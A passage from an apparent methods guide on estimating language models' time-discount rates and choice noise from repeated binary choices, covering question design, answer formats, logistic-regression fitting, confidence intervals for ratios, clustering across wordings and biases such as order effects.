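About 150 draws at each of the 55% and 159% questions would estimate δ to within about 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The other five questions test the model's fit. Atkinson and Woods warn that a design with only as many distinct questions as parameters can't reveal a poor fit, since two parameters can match any two shares. They also suggest keeping probabilities between 0.15 and 0.85 as a general guide.

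The 12-month and 3-month delays have no question at 18% because the later reward would have to be smaller than the sooner one. The test is also weak at 3 months. If the true break-even rate were 300% instead of 100%, the share of answers choosing the later reward at an offered rate of 100% would fall only from 50% to 41%. Detecting that drop with 80% probability would take about 270 draws.

Some models hardly vary their answers when a question is repeated. At a 12-month delay, a model with a discount rate of 10% and a μ of 0.02 would accept an offered rate of 6.7% about 18% of the time and a rate of 13.4% about 82% of the time. On a grid of 5%, 10% and 25%, only the 10% question would be useful. If the model always refuses one rate and always accepts the one above it, the next question should offer a rate between them, because repeating either question adds almost no information.

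### The sooner date and the unit of reward

Many experiments make the sooner option immediate. Fish and colleagues offered $100 "right now", and Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, also offered a choice between an immediate payment and a later one. Goli and Singh postponed the sooner option by one month, which guards against present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards.

Present bias can badly distort a fitted rate. Suppose a chooser discounts at 10% a year and also cuts the value of any delayed reward by a fifth. If the sooner reward is available today, the break-even annual rate is about 1,500% for a one-month delay, 38% for twelve months and 19% for thirty-six. If both rewards are in the future, the cut applies to both and cancels, so the break-even rate is 10% at every delay.

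An immediate option is still worth including if the real decisions of interest involve money today. Under constant discounting, the sooner date has no effect on the choice when the gap between the two dates is fixed. An experimenter can test this by offering the same two rewards with the sooner one due today, in a month and in a year. If the model chooses the later reward more or less often as the dates move, that would be evidence against a constant rate.

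An invented currency has no market interest rate. With dollars, a model might compare the offer with what a bank pays, and δ would then estimate the interest rate the model used. But nobody knows what an invented token buys, and Goli and Singh worried that the currency's name might affect the answers, so they also ran the questions in US dollars and Danish kroner.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, note that people's discount rates fall as rewards grow. The ratio rule does not include this effect, so it is best to keep the sooner reward fixed in the main questions and test the effect of reward size separately.

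Small rewards also cause rounding problems. For a rate of 10% a year over one month, Goli and Singh rounded the later reward down from 1,007.97 to 1,007 tokens, which implies a rate of only 8.7%. With a sooner reward of 100 tokens, rounding down would have reduced the later reward from 100.80 to 100, making the two rewards equal. The fit should use the amounts shown to the model, not the intended rates.

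### Who is choosing

The prompt also has to specify whose choice it is. Goli and Singh told the model to assume it was a survey participant, so their δ describes how the model plays an unspecified person. Fish and colleagues had the model choose for a user, which measures something closer to advice. A third option is to ask the model to choose for itself.

These roles can produce different answers. Ross and colleagues gave GPT-4 choices about risk and had it both play people of different ages and advise them. GPT-4 became less loss averse when it played a teenager, but it advised senior citizens to be less loss averse than teenagers and middle-aged people. Mazyaki and colleagues compared prompts that set a future or present orientation, prompts that assigned an identity, and prompts that asked the model to choose as an AI decision-maker. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later options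 when the prompt was future-oriented, but they adapted only partly to different identities. The models that reasoned correctly about time orientation were also future-oriented when deciding for themselves.

The user framing suits a study of how an assistant will handle someone's savings, while the survey framing suits comparisons with human participants. Choices the model makes for itself are harder to interpret because it has no obvious use for the money. An experimenter comparing roles should estimate the discount rate separately for each, since pooling them would average different quantities.

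### Answer format and refusals

A one-token answer preserves the link between μ and the sampling temperature. Buchanan and Foster ended their prompt with "I choose Option" so that the next token would be a letter. For models with public weights, they could then read the scores of both letters, which give the exact choice probability without sampling. Some vocabularies contain several versions of a letter, for example with and without a leading space, and the probabilities of these versions have to be added.

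Having the model reason before it answers is the better format if it will also reason when people use it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that written reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters favor the present more strongly but made one with 8 billion more patient. Reasoning may also reduce the variation in a model's choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, a Qwen3 model that reasoned about gambles switched almost completely between the gamble and the sure amount at the point where their expected values were equal. When choices vary this little, a finer grid of offered rates is more useful than asking the same question repeatedly.

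When a model explains its reasoning, researchers also need a reliable way to extract its choice. Goli and Singh sent each explanation back to the model and asked it to print only the option it had chosen.

A model may reply that it has no preferences instead of choosing. Goli and Singh reduced such refusals by writing the model's first reply themselves, so that it appeared to agree to take part at the start of every conversation. Their estimates therefore apply to answers given after that apparent agreement.

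The experimenter should leave refusals out of the likelihood but report how many there were for each question. Suppose a hundred draws give 40 later choices, 40 sooner choices and 20 refusals. Half the valid answers are later choices, but if the model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have chosen the sooner option, the underlying share of later choices is closer to 40%. The problem can be large. In Buchanan and Foster's test, Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the two letters.

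### Order, wording and number of draws

For each question, the experimenter should list the sooner option first in exactly half of the draws and record the two halves separately, because a pooled share of 50% can come from a model that always picks the first option. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that shares near 50% in one of their tests came from the position of the options, not real uncertainty. If being listed first adds a constant to an option's log-odds, averaging the log-odds of choosing the sooner option across the two orders removes it. If the first option is always labeled "A", swapping the options can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for "A", so the experimenter needs to swap the labels separately.

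More draws make the estimate for one wording more precise, but they give no information about other wordings. Suppose that ln(1 + δ) varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the experimenter can collect 1,000 draws at a 12-month delay near break-even, with a μ of 0.5. Using them all on one wording gives a standard error of 0.20 for the average across wordings. Using 100 draws on each of ten wordings reduces it to 0.07.

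Fish and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, as did Buchanan and Foster for their main estimates, while Ross and colleagues sampled 100. Fish and colleagues also repeated their one-year questions with 36 different user names, which had no significant effect on the fitted rates. But adding a name changes a question only slightly. Buchanan and Foster made larger changes by rewriting their question as a compact table and in neutral synonyms, which is a better example to follow when testing wording.

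### Temperature

If the interface allows it, a temperature of 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unscaled. Changing the temperature between questions adds no information about preferences. Buchanan and Foster also set top-p to 1, because lower values remove the least likely tokens before sampling. At a top-p of 0.9, an option with a 5% chance would never appear, so the model would look more decisive than it is.

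Experimenters can't set the temperature in some current interfaces. Restricting a study to models with adjustable settings, as Buchanan and Foster did, excludes many of the most capable systems. For these, an experimenter can keep the provider's default and still estimate δ, but the fitted μ then describes the product as supplied. If the answers barely vary, the experimenter should spend the remaining budget on closely spaced rates and more wordings.

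### Control questions

A few additional questions can show whether δ is worth estimating. The simplest offers two rewards on the same date, such as 1,000 or 1,500 tokens in twelve months. Discounting has no effect here, so the log-odds of choosing the larger reward are ln(1.5)/μ, and the question measures μ by itself. If the model takes the larger reward 99% of the time, μ is about 0.09. If the questions with different dates then give a μ of 0.5, the model handles delays much less consistently than amounts, and no single μ describes both.

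As a second control, Fish and colleagues added a sentence saying that the user wanted choices consistent with a given annual interest rate, between 1% and 20%. They chose amounts close to the point where the answer should change. The fifteen models they tested this way scored between 0.94 and 1.00. A model that fails this test can't do the arithmetic, so its ordinary answers would be poor evidence of how patient it is. The stated rate was continuously compounded, so 20% corresponds to a δ of 22.1%.

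Other controls test more basic abilities:

- Two identical options should each receive half of the choices. Buchanan and Foster used such pairs to measure the effect of position and labels.
- Some money should beat none, and a longer wait should not make a reward more attractive. Only three of the nine models that Ross and colleagues tested in 2024 passed both checks.
- A deadline should rule out a reward that arrives after it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Their main model chose the late sum about half of the time.

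The controls should use the same role, format and settings as the main questions, because a model that passes them when it reasons before answering may fail them when it has to answer in one token.

### What to record

For each draw, the data file should contain:

- the exact model version and the date, since providers can change what a general model name refers to
- the full prompt, including its language, the assigned role and any reply written for the model
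- both amounts and both dates as the model saw them
- the order and labels of the options, and an identifier for the wording
- the temperature, top-p and reasoning settings, or a note that the provider's defaults applied
- the complete reply, any visible reasoning, the extracted choice, and whether the reply was a refusal or unreadable
- whether the question belonged to the first round, the second round or the controls

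## Maximising the likelihood and reporting the uncertainty

For each draw, let y be 1 if the language model chose the later option and 0 if it chose the sooner one, and let p be the probability of the later option under the ratio rule. The best-fitting δ and μ give the highest value of the log-likelihood:

ln L = Σ [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

All draws in a cell have the same p, so counts are enough. If k of the n valid draws in a cell are for the later option, the same sum becomes

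ln L = Σ [k × ln p + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)]

Buchanan and Foster use this grouped form for models that return only sampled choices. The full probability of k later choices in n draws also includes a factor for the number of orders in which they could occur. That factor doesn't depend on δ or μ, so leaving it out doesn't move the maximum. Goli and Singh set y to 1 for the sooner option instead, which gives the same estimates.

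### A logistic regression without an intercept

The log-odds of the ratio rule are a weighted sum of two known quantities, the log of the reward ratio and the delay in years:

log-odds = b1 × ln(r2/r1) + b2 × (d/12)

b1 = 1/μ

b2 = −ln(1 + δ)/μ

This is a logistic regression, which any statistics package can fit. The two original parameters follow from the coefficients:

μ = 1/b1

δ = exp(−b2/b1) − 1

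The regression has no intercept because two equal rewards on the same date make both predictors zero, and the ratio rule then gives each option a probability of 50%. An intercept would add a constant preference for or against the later option, whatever the rewards and dates. Most software includes one by default. In R, the "0" in this command removes it:

`glm(cbind(later, sooner) ~ 0 + log(r2/r1) + I(d/12), family = binomial)`

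The economists Freeman and Laughren (2024) fitted human choices in a similar way in *Task completion without commitment*. They asked people to choose between doing a tedious task today and doing it on a later day, when the amount of work might be different. They then fitted a logistic regression without an intercept and computed the daily discount factor as a ratio of two coefficients.

### Why the coefficients are easier to search

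The log-likelihood is concave in b1 and b2, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Each draw contributes the logarithm of a logistic probability, which is concave in the log-odds. Because the log-odds are linear in b1 and b2, each contribution is also concave in b1 and b2, and so is their sum.

The likelihood peaks at a single point only if the questions include at least two offered rates. Varying only the delay doesn't help, because the two predictors then stay in fixed proportion and many pairs of b1 and b2 give identical probabilities.

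Searching over δ and μ directly leads to the same maximum, but the maximum is harder to find because the log-likelihood flattens as μ grows. Suppose a language model answers two questions with a 12-month delay, 100 times each. It chooses the later option 36 times at an offered rate of 50% and 69 times at 200%. The log-likelihood is −127.3 at the best-fitting values and levels off at −138.6 as μ grows, which is its value when both options are equally likely to be chosen.

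The surface curves upward on the way to that plateau, and there Newton's method, the standard algorithm for such problems, steps in the wrong direction. With δ fixed at 100% and μ starting at 1, the first step moves μ to 2.07, although the best value is about 0.5. Searching over b1 and b2, starting from zero, gets close to the answer in one step.

A negative coefficient b1 means the model became less likely to wait when the later reward grew. No positive μ can describe this, so a search over only positive values of μ would hide the problem.

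### The procedure

1. In each cell, count the valid draws n and the later choices k, leaving out refusals.
2. Compute ln(r2/r1) from the amounts the model saw, and d/12 from the dates.
3. Check that at least two offered rates produced a mixture of answers.
4. Start with b1 = 0 and b2 = 0, which makes every p equal to 0.5.
5. Compute p for each cell, and the difference k − np between the recorded and expected numbers of later choices.
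6. Update the coefficients with the formula below.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the coefficients stop changing.
8. If b1 is clearly above zero, convert the coefficients to μ and δ and compute an interval for each.

Let x be the column of the two predictors for a cell. The update in step 6 is

new b = old b + I⁻¹ × s

s = Σ (k − np) × x

I = Σ n × p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

The matrix I measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. Its inverse at the last step gives the variances and covariance of b1 and b2. Statistics packages carry out steps 4 to 7 automatically.

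### A fit by hand

With only two questions and two unknowns, the best fit reproduces both shares exactly, so the example above needs no search. The recorded log-odds are

at 50%: ln(36/64) = −0.575

at 200%: ln(69/31) = 0.800

The delay is the same in both questions, so subtracting one from the other removes b2:

b1 = (0.800 + 0.575) / (ln 3 − ln 1.5) = 1.375 / 0.693 = 1.984

The question at 50% then gives the other coefficient:

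b2 = −0.575 − 1.984 × ln 1.5 = −1.380

The noise parameter μ is 1/1.984, or about 0.50. The ratio 1.380/1.984 is 0.695, so the language model's discount rate δ is exp(0.695) − 1, or about 100% a year. Newton's method reaches 1.904 and −1.332 after one step, and 1.984 and −1.380 after two.

### An interval for the discount rate

The delta method turns the uncertainty in b1 and b2 into an interval for δ by treating their ratio as a straight line close to the estimate. It works better on ln(1 + δ) than on δ itself, because the resulting limits can never fall below −100%. Write λ for ln(1 + δ), which equals −b2/b1. Its variance is approximately

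Var(λ) = [Var(b2) + 2λ × Cov(b1, b2) + λ² × Var(b1)] / b1²

A recorded log-odds has a variance of about 1/(n × p(1 − p)), which is 0.0434 for the question at 50% and 0.0468 for the one at 200%. Carrying these through the two equations for b1 and b2 gives Var(b1) = 0.188, Var(b2) = 0.125 and Cov(b1, b2) = −0.139. Then

Var(λ) = (0.1250 − 0.1929 + 0.0907) / 3.938 = 0.0058

The standard error is 0.076, the square root of the estimated variance. A 95% interval for λ is 0.695 ± 1.96 × 0.076, or 0.546 to 0.845. Converting both ends back to δ gives an interval of about 73% to 133% a year.

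The same calculation on the logarithm of μ gives an interval of 0.33 to 0.77. Two hundred draws therefore give a less precise estimate of the noise than of the discount rate, at least with these two questions.

### When the delta method fails

The estimate of λ has b1 in its denominator. If b1 could plausibly be zero, the ratio could take almost any value, but the delta method still gives a finite interval. Buchanan and Foster therefore recommend the method only when zero is not a plausible value for the denominator. Overcoming this problem may take a lot of data. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reports cases in which delta-method intervals needed more than 100,000 observations to come reasonably close to their stated confidence level.

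Fieller's method avoids dividing by b1. For any candidate λ, it checks whether b2 + λ × b1 is close enough to zero, and it keeps all the candidates that satisfy

(b2 + λ × b1)² ≤ 3.84 × [Var(b2) + 2λ × Cov(b1, b2) + λ² × Var(b1)]

The number 3.84 is 1.96 squared. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the result is an ordinary interval only when the denominator differs significantly from zero. Otherwise, the result may rule out some values but have no upper limit, or it may rule out no values at all. Franz also cites a theorem that any method that always returns a bounded result may fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount.

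A profile-likelihood interval contains every δ for which the log-likelihood, maximised over μ, is within 1.92 of its overall maximum. Whatever the value of δ, the model's choice probabilities approach one half as μ goes to infinity. If the log-likelihood with all probabilities equal to one half is within 1.92 of the maximum, the interval therefore includes every discount rate.

The table compares the three methods on pairs of 12-month questions. The first number in each pair gives the later choices at 50%, and the second gives those at 200%.

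| Later choices | Estimate of δ | Delta method | Fieller | Profile likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 69 of 100 | 100% | 73% to 133% | 68% to 134% | 69% to 134% |
| 4 and 7 of 10 | 88% | 10% to 220% | any rate | any rate |
| 20 and 26 of 100 | 2,425% | −79% to 310,000% | above 378% | above 384% |

In the first row, the choice of method makes little difference. In the second, the delta method gives an interval that looks informative, even though choosing at random could easily have produced the same twenty answers.

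The third row shows a language model that usually refuses to wait and responds only weakly to the reward. The delta interval includes a rate of 100%, but a chooser with that rate would take the later option more than half the time when offered 200%. Fieller's method correctly excludes the 100% rate and sets no upper limit. Its result also includes rates below −83%, but these require a negative b1, which would mean the model prefers smaller rewards.

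The delta method is adequate when b1 is many standard errors above zero. Otherwise, Fieller's method or the profile likelihood should replace it. The usual bootstrap does not solve the problem, because it also returns finite limits, and Franz's simulations show that it fails when the denominator is close to zero.

Franz also points out that if researchers estimate many rates and publish only those with bounded intervals, the published intervals may contain the true value much less often than 95% of the time. A comparison of twenty language models should therefore list the models whose intervals are unbounded.

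### Repeated draws are not separate subjects

The interval of 73% to 133% is correct for one wording of the questions, if each draw came from a fresh conversation and the ratio rule holds. It doesn't show how much the estimate would change if the experimenter phrased the choice differently.

A thousand draws from a language model all come from the same probabilities, which depend partly on the wording of the prompt, so they don't show how much preferences vary in the way that answers from a thousand people would. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication to analyse repeated answers as though they came from separate participants.

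The sample size that matters is the number of independently sampled units. Freeman and Laughren had 743 choices from 52 people, so they grouped the choices into 52 clusters. When one language model answers several versions of a question, each wording is a cluster. The right grouping depends on the intended conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt and all its paraphrases into one cluster, which suits a comparison across different prompts. A study of one kind of choice has to treat paraphrases as separate clusters, because its conclusion must generalize across them.

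#### How much precision clustering removes

If answers within a cluster resemble one another, a sample is worth fewer independent answers than it contains. With m draws per cluster and a correlation of ρ between draws in the same cluster, the number of draws has to be divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 120 prompts each received 20 answers from four models. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which measured how readily Gemini models flatter or agree with users, found that its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones and that its reported confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Both studies used prompts on varied subjects, so their correlations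 may not apply to rewordings of a single choice, and the experimenter has to measure how much the discount rate varies between wordings.

A simple way to do this is to fit λ separately for each wording and treat the estimates as the data. Suppose there are ten wordings, each with 200 draws as in the worked example, and the estimates average 0.693 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The standard error of the average is 0.16/√10, or 0.051. With ten wordings, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval for δ is 78% to 124%. Treating all 2,000 draws as independent would give 91% to 110%, which is less than half as wide.

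Drawing more answers from the same ten wordings would barely help. Sampling noise gives each wording's estimate a standard error of 0.076, and removing it entirely would reduce the standard error of the average only from 0.051 to 0.044. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general rule that further draws have little effect once the sampling variance of a question's average score is much smaller than the variance between questions.

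Reading a language model's choice probabilities directly, as Buchanan and Foster did, removes the sampling noise but leaves the uncertainty from the choice of questions and wordings and from the assumed form of the utility model.

#### Clustered errors and resampling

If separate fits are too unstable, one can fit all the wordings together and correct the standard errors. For each wording w, add up the terms (k − np) × x over all its cells to get s_w. The corrected variance matrix is

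V = I⁻¹ × (Σ s_w s_wᵀ) × I⁻¹

If one wording makes the later option more attractive throughout, the differences between recorded and expected choices for that wording mostly have the same sign, so s_w is large and the standard errors grow. The delta method and Fieller's method can both use V in place of the ordinary variances. The profile likelihood treats every draw as independent, so it can't use V without further adjustment.

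Alternatively, the experimenter can resample the wordings by picking ten at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and refit the model using all the draws that belong to each pick. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the λ estimates form the interval. Resampling individual draws instead would repeat the mistake of treating draws from the same wording as independent.

Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin recommends bias-corrected errors when there are fewer than roughly 20 clusters, and treats results from fewer than five as descriptions of the cases tested. With ten wordings, the interval based on separate fits is the simplest choice. With only one wording, the experimenter should say that the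 interval covers only sampling noise.

Clustering at too low a level also understates the uncertainty. Goli and Singh clustered the intervals around their choice shares by cell, with one cell for each combination of language, delay and offered rate. This allows for similarity among draws of the same question, but not for a translation that makes waiting sound more attractive in all 63 cells of a language.

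A comparison between two language models can be more precise than either estimate alone. If both models answer the same wordings, one can subtract their λ values wording by wording and compute an interval for the average difference. Wording effects that the models share then cancel. When the two sets of estimates vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the difference compared with using independent sets of wordings.

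### Perfectly separated answers

Suppose that, with a 12-month delay, a language model refuses an offered rate of 50% in all 20 draws and accepts 75% in all 20. Any δ between 50% and 75% correctly predicts both answers, and reducing μ makes those answers more probable. At a δ of 60%, the log-likelihood rises from −7.9 when μ is 0.05 to −0.03 when μ is 0.01, and approaches its upper limit of 0 as μ goes to 0. It approaches the same limit at a δ of 55% or 70%, so the data can't distinguish between these rates.

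Statisticians call this complete separation. The coefficient b1 rises and b2 falls without limit, and *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) describes such estimates as being "at infinity". Software may give a warning, or it may stop at a large, arbitrary value and print a very large standard error. The δ computed from those coefficients depends partly on where the search stopped.

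The simplest remedy is to report what the answers establish, a discount rate between 50% and 75%. The answers also limit the noise, since a μ above about 0.026 would lower the log-likelihood by more than 1.92, even with the most favorable δ. Concluding that μ is exactly zero would be too strong. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) points out that a fit at infinity implies that no other data could have occurred, even though the observed data are only a sample.

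Offering rates between 50% and 75% would narrow the range, but at least two offered rates must produce mixed answers for both parameters to have finite, nonzero estimates. If only one does, say 60%, the best fit puts δ at exactly 60% and μ at zero, whatever the proportions of the mixture.

Adding a prior, a mild preference for moderate coefficients, also produces finite estimates. Firth's method is a common choice, and *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) notes that the method's estimates exist even under complete separation. With two questions, it amounts to adding half an answer to each count, so 0 of 20 becomes 0.5 of 21. The estimates are then δ = 62% and μ = 0.021. The 62% is just the midpoint of the two offered rates on a logarithmic scale. A prior is most useful when a study compares many models and only a few have separated answers, but the report for those few should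 still give the full range.

### Answers that ignore the reward

The opposite problem arises when a model's choices don't depend on the size of the later reward. Then b1 is close to zero, and dividing by it makes δ meaningless. Suppose a language model takes the later option 20 times in a hundred at 50% and 22 times at 200%. The formula gives a discount rate of about 432,000%. Swapping the two counts barely changes the data, but the formula then gives −99.9%.

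Goli and Singh found that, within each language and delay, an extra 1,000 tokens changed GPT-3.5's probability of waiting by 0.001, with a standard error of 0.001.

A prior won't solve the problem of estimating δ here, because the answers contain almost no information about it and the estimate would mostly reflect the prior. More draws would measure b1 more precisely but would not make the choices depend on the reward. A few much larger later rewards are worth trying first, in case the original offers were all too small to matter. If b1 still doesn't differ clearly from zero, the experimenter should not report a discount rate.

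The coefficients are still worth publishing. If b1 is near zero and b2 is clearly negative, the language model avoids delay whatever it is offered, while if both are near zero, it chooses at random. Reporting both coefficients with clustered standard errors, along with the share of later choices at each delay, lets readers see which pattern occurred.

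## What distorts the two estimates and how to detect it

The intervals in the previous section are correct only if the ratio rule describes how the language model chooses. The rule leaves out several things that can affect those choices, so the estimate of δ or μ can be badly wrong even when the fit converges and the intervals are narrow.

### Order effects

Suppose a model's true log-odds of choosing the later option are 1, but listing that option first raises them by 2 and listing it second lowers them by 2. The model then chooses the later option 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other. Averaging over equal numbers of both orders gives 61%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.45.

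This shrinkage affects every question, so the choices seem to respond weakly to value and the fitted μ is too large. For example, if a chooser with a discount rate δ of 100% and a μ of 0.5 answers 12-month questions at offered rates of 50% and 200%, the order effect above makes the balanced shares of later choices 44% and 59%. Fitting the model to these shares gives a δ of 99% and a μ of 1.15.

Balancing therefore protects δ but not μ here, and only when the offers lie on both sides of the break-even rate. If the same chooser answers 36-month questions at 5% and 50%, for example, the balanced fit gives a δ of 79%. Even a small imbalance, with the sooner option first in 60% of draws, raises the 12-month break-even rate from 100% to 180%.

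The sign of an order effect is a large gap between the two halves of the data, such as the 95% and 27% above. To repair the fit, let s be 1 when the later option comes first and −1 when it comes second, and add a position term:

log-odds = b1 × ln(r2/r1) + b2 × (d/12) + a × s

Adding a position term leaves the formulas for δ and μ unchanged and, in a balanced design, barely reduces precision. Goli and Singh listed the sooner option first in half of the draws, but their likelihood has no position term, so any order effect in GPT-4 would have inflated their estimate of μ.

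#### Measured order effects in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster measured order effects in their twelve models. The results concern investment risk and not delay, but the format of two lettered options is the same. Before estimating anything, they ran six consistency checks, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the share of probability that goes to the letters on offer. Eleven models scored at least 0.90, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76.
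- Reflexivity requires two identical investments to be equally likely choices. Scores ran from 0.000 to 0.836.
- Monotonicity requires an investment with a higher return and less risk to be the likelier choice. Every model scored 1.000.
- Transitivity requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857 and the others at least 0.957.
- Continuity requires a point of indifference somewhere along the way as one investment gradually improves from worse than another to better. Every model scored 1.000.
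- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two investments to stay the same when a clearly worse third one joins them. Scores ran from 0.122 to 0.920.

For the seven models with public weights, they read the scores of the two letters directly. They showed each pair of investments in both orders, subtracted one score gap from the other and halved the result, which removes the effect of position. For the five proprietary models, they drew 20 answers to each of 400 pairs in each order and fitted a logistic regression with a term for the first option. In the table, κ is how strongly the scores respond to value and β is risk aversion:

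| Model | Estimated from | Reflexivity | Independence | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | scores | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | scores | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | scores | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | scores | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | scores | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | scores | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
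| Llama 3.1 70B | scores | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | choices | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | choices | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | choices | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | choices | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | choices | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

All twelve models were risk averse, though to different degrees. For an investment with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, a β of 0.003 lowers its value by about 3 points and a β of 0.011 lowers it by about 11.

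A low reflexivity score is harmless by itself because the two options are the same, but position also decides choices between different options that are close in value. Among the models with public weights, the same letter won in both orders in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better in every respect, 14% of real trade-offs between return and risk, and 42% of pairs of equal estimated value. Questions near the break-even rate are therefore the most informative about δ but also the most affected by order.

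The position effect isn't constant either. For Qwen3 14B it averaged 1.4 in log-odds across the estimation questions, whereas a reflexivity of 0.001 corresponds to about 7.6. For Qwen3 8B it changed sign when Buchanan and Foster replaced their chosen questions with randomly drawn ones. A single position term therefore only partly corrects for the effect. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders for each question is safer, because it works even if the effect differs between questions. However, it requires mixed answers in both orders, and so more draws.

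The average position effect grew in magnitude when four models explained their reasoning before choosing. It went from 0.2 to 2.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.4 to 1.5 in Ministral 3 8B, from 0.7 to 2.1 in Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.3 to −1.1 in Qwen3 8B, where it also changed sign. The shift of 2 in the example above is therefore realistic.

Wording also affected β, at least for some models. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 with the original question, 0.0058 with neutral synonyms and 0.0002 with a compact table. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across all three. A position term can't correct for this, so the experimenter still needs to use several wordings.

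Buchanan and Foster also tested their estimator on preferences they had created by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new questions, they recovered estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall inside the 95% intervals, but intervals calculated from their standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) exclude both. The estimates are still close, and the same exercise would be a good test of a discount-rate estimator. Training also raised reflexivity to about 0.99, so such models need not have a strong order effect.

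### A fixed dislike of the later option

A model may favor the word "sooner", or an earlier date, by the same amount whether the extra wait is a month or three years. Suppose this lowers the log-odds of the later option by c in every question. The break-even rate i then satisfies

ln(1 + i) = ln(1 + δ) + 12μc/d

The last term shrinks as the delay d grows, so the break-even rate falls with the delay even though δ is constant. The table compares a chooser of this kind, with a δ of 30%, a μ of 0.1 and a c of 1, with an unbiased chooser and a hyperbolic one. Each cell gives the break-even rate and the later reward that matches 1,000 tokens in one month:

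| Chooser | 1-month delay | 12-month delay | 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 30% | 30% (1,022) | 30% (1,300) | 30% (2,197) |
| Constant 30% with a fixed bias | 332% (1,130) | 44% (1,437) | 34% (2,428) |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.453 a year | 54% (1,036) | 44% (1,437) | 32% (2,310) |

The 332% estimate reflects only about 108 extra tokens. The biased chooser requires a premium of 10.5% to take the later option at all, plus 30% a year for the wait. The 10.5% premium adds little to the estimated annual rate when the delay is three years, but accounts for most of it when the delay is one month.

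In both of the lower rows, the rate falls from 44% at 12 months to about 33% at 36 months, so someone who asked only those two questions could easily report hyperbolic discounting. The one-month question distinguishes the hyperbolic chooser from the biased one. At an offered rate of 54%, the hyperbolic chooser takes the later option 50% of the time, compared with 30% for the biased chooser. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 45 draws.

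The repair is to put back the intercept that the ratio rule leaves out:

log-odds = b0 + b1 × ln(r2/r1) + b2 × (d/12) + a × s

In this example b0 is −1, and δ = exp(−b2/b1) − 1 recovers the 30%. The intercept applies to the later option wherever it is listed, whereas the position term changes sign when the options swap places. If the later option is always listed second, no fit can separate the two.

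The data must also include at least two delays, because with only one, the intercept and the delay term are both constants and can't be estimated separately. Even with equal numbers of break-even draws at 12 and 36 months, including the intercept makes the standard error of ln(1 + δ) 2.2 times as large. Adding the same number of draws at one month as at each of the other delays reduces this factor to 1.5. Short delays provide little direct information about δ, but they make the estimate of the intercept more precise.

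Whether the intercept is a distortion depends on what the estimate is for. A reluctance to wait at all is a kind of impatience, and it will affect the model's decisions about short delays. But it isn't a yearly rate, and including it in δ makes the estimate depend on which delays the experimenter chose.

Present bias can look exactly like a fixed dislike of the later option. If the sooner reward is due today, a present-biased chooser who cuts the value of every delayed reward by 9.5% has the same break-even rates as the chooser in the table who dislikes the later option. Moving the sooner reward to next month removes the effect of present bias but not that of the fixed dislike.

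### A discount rate that changes with the delay

Sometimes the rate really does fall. Under hyperbolic discounting, with T1 and T2 the two dates in years, the ratio rule becomes

log-odds = (1/μ) × [ln(r2/r1) − ln((1 + kT2)/(1 + kT1))]

One can estimate k and μ by trying a range of values for k, fitting μ for each and keeping the pair with the highest likelihood. Measuring present bias only requires adding a predictor to the constant-rate regression that equals 1 when the sooner reward is due today and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient can be estimated only if the data include both immediate and postponed sooner rewards, which Goli and Singh's data do not.

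Hyperbolic discounting shows most clearly when both reward dates are moved later by the same amount. For the hyperbolic chooser in the table, the break-even rate for a 12-month delay is 44% when the sooner reward arrives in one month and 23% when it arrives in 25 months. With a μ of 0.1, the share of later choices at an offered rate of 44% would rise from 50% to 82%. Under a constant rate, with or without a fixed bias, that share would not change.

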